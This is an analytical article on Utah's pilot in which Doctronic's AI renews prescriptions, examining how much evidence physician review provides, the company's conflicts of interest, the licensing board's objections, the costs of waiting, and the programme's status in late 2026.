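Even a perfect record in phase one would leave a lot of uncertainty. If the true rate of serious errors is p, the chance of finding none in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with a perfect record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

An AI that made serious errors in 1.2% of renewals (3/250, or about one in 83) would still have about a 5% chance of completing the 250 cases in phase one without a serious error.

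To support a limit of one serious error in 1,000 cases, physicians would have to review about 3,000 cases and find none. If they found one error, they would need about 4,700 cases in total. Phases one and two together cover only 1,250 patients.

These numbers also assume that reviewers notice every serious error. The last column below assumes that they notice a third.

| Cases with no serious error found | Highest compatible rate if reviewers notice every error | If they notice one in three |
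|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 3.6% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 0.72% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| 9,000 | 0.03% | 0.1% |

An average over all drugs can also hide a problem with one of them. With 250 patients and about 190 drugs, some drugs may come up once or not at all. If most of the renewals were for blood pressure tablets, finding no errors would be little evidence that the system handles blood thinners safely.

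Phase three would eventually supply more evidence, but some patients would be harmed in the meantime if the AI made serious errors. Suppose the AI issues 10,000 renewals a month, ten of them seriously wrong. Physicians who check a random 5% would review one of these ten every two months on average. If they catch a third of the errors they review, they would catch one about every six months, and by then about 60 patients would have received a seriously wrong renewal. Checking 10% would cut the wait to about three months and the number of patients to about 30.

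The state could shorten the wait by planting test cases, such as a simulated patient who mentions black stools (a sign of bleeding) while renewing a blood thinner. It could run thousands of these tests without risk to anyone. They would supplement the review of real cases.

### Why the company's physicians need an outside check

Physicians working for Doctronic reviewed the cases in the published results. They may be conscientious, but their employer benefits when they agree with the AI, because agreement helps move the programme to the next phase. They also decide which escalations were overly cautious, and the company may use those judgments to make the system escalate less often.

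The evidence from before the launch had the same weakness. Doctronic's proposal to the state relied on a study of 500 urgent-care consultations in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. Both of the company's founders co-wrote the study, and treating urgent-care patients is a different task from renewing long-term prescriptions.

The agreement also reduces one of the usual pressures on a prescriber to be careful. The state promises not to enforce certain rules on professional conduct against a physician merely for being the named prescriber on an AI renewal. It is unclear how far this protects a physician who reviewed the renewal carelessly. Patients can still sue, but Doctronic asserted in its terms of service that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. In May, the Office proposed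 deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for claims about renewals. The Office's slides for the board list changes to the terms among the programme's improvements.

In March 2026 there were no plans for an independent evaluation, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). The state has since started one, which the slides describe as third-party validation of the reported data. That could be fairly narrow, because an auditor could confirm that physicians agreed with 91% of recommendations without learning whether any of those renewals hurt someone. In a stronger evaluation, outside doctors would decide each case from the patient's full record before seeing the AI's recommendation, and evaluators would contact patients some weeks later to ask what had happened.

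The state also received an outside report on attempts to misuse the system, which found potential vulnerabilities. The Office concluded that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely and would prevent the AI from supplying controlled substances.

### The licensing board's objections

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the programme's immediate suspension in a letter that 11 of its 14 members signed. They objected that they had learned of the programme only after it was running. They also argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical decision, because a patient may need a different dose, develop side effects or start another drug that interacts with the first. Without one, patients could stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

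The state refused the next day, in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). It argued mainly that the programme was already operating safely because a physician was reviewing every renewal. It added that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, that the AI asks the questions a doctor would ask, and that the Office could cancel the programme at any time. It invited the board to examine the results but complained that the members had written their letter outside a public meeting.

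This answers the objection only for phase one. The programme is meant to find out whether the physician can be removed, so the physician's presence cannot show that the later phases will be safe. The American College of Physicians took up this point and urged the board to oppose autonomous renewals until independently validated evidence shows that they are safe and effective. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) also argued that renewal often requires individual judgement and is not a low-risk administrative task.

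Later events also give some support to the complaint about consultation. Clinical experts had removed several risky drugs from the list before launch, but flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms, remained. After members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns in public, the Office proposed removing flecainide and adding screening questions about bleeding before each renewal of a blood thinner, with a physician visit after about 90 days. The slides confirm that the state removed one drug but don't name it.

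Critics demanded that Doctronic obtain each patient's medical record or arrange a telehealth appointment. The Office instead recommended in its memo that the company encourage patients to do one or the other and record their reasons if they decline. It argued that telehealth doctors and pharmacists already renew drugs without full records, but conceded that a patient's history matters most in long-term illness.

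### The harm from waiting

Patients who cannot renew a prescription may stop taking a drug they need. Medical Economics (2026) cites a survey in which new patients in large American cities waited an average of about 26 days for an appointment. According to the Office's memo, 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. The memo also cites an estimate that not taking medication as prescribed is associated with about 125,000 American deaths a year. Faster renewals could prevent only some of these deaths, because people also stop for other reasons, such as side effects. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other co-founder, attributed about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting prescriptions, and even that includes patients who cannot afford the drug.

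These figures are good evidence for letting patients renew through an AI, but weaker evidence for removing the physician. A patient in phase one already avoids the 26-day wait for an appointment. Removing the physician would shorten the wait only by the time between the AI's recommendation and the physician's approval, which could be minutes or days depending on how many physicians the company employs.

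Suppose the AI makes ten serious errors in 10,000 renewals, each of which would seriously harm a patient if not caught, and reviewers catch a third of them. Review then protects about three patients. If waiting for review seriously harmed more than three of the 10,000, patients would be better off without review. An hour's wait is unlikely to do that much harm, but a wait of several days might, especially for patients who have already run out of a blood thinner or a heart drug. Utah has not published the waiting time for review, so it is impossible to tell which case is closer to reality.

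Doctronic could also shorten the wait without giving up review, by putting patients who are about to run out at the front of the queue. Utah already lets pharmacists supply an emergency refill of many drugs without the prescriber's permission, for 30 days or the quantity last dispensed. A patient waiting for approval could get one if the pharmacy has the prescription on file.

Cost is a stronger reason to remove the physician. The whole $4 renewal fee would pay for two minutes of review by a physician who costs $120 an hour. If the company raised the fee, some patients might go without the drug.

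Faster renewals could also weaken a protection other than human review. Stanford Law School notes that doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in and check for other health problems. A renewal gives patients what they asked for, but it can harm them, unlike the insurance payments that Anthropic exempts from review.

### The position in December 2026

In July, Doctronic expected to move to fully automated refills soon, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). The same article reports that none of the five AI specialists overseeing the programme was a doctor. The Office has since formed a joint working group with the licensing board, and its slides list several clinicians on a wider advisory group.

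The original 12 months ended on 24 October 2026. The agreement allowed one extension of up to a year, but it is unclear whether the Office granted it or whether Doctronic has left phase one. No results from the independent evaluation had appeared by early December.

Utah expanded the approach in October with three more programmes, which cover first prescriptions for acne, prescription refills and care plans for pelvic floor therapy (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). All three could eventually operate without human review (Vaidya, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*, 2026). This time the state announced outside evaluators along with the programmes (Stevens, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, 2026).

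Nolla Health's acne programme also has three stages of physician review, according to Bruce (2026) in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. Its AI has a harder task than Doctronic's in one respect, because a first prescription lacks the safeguards of a renewal, where a clinician has already chosen the drug and the patient has already taken it.
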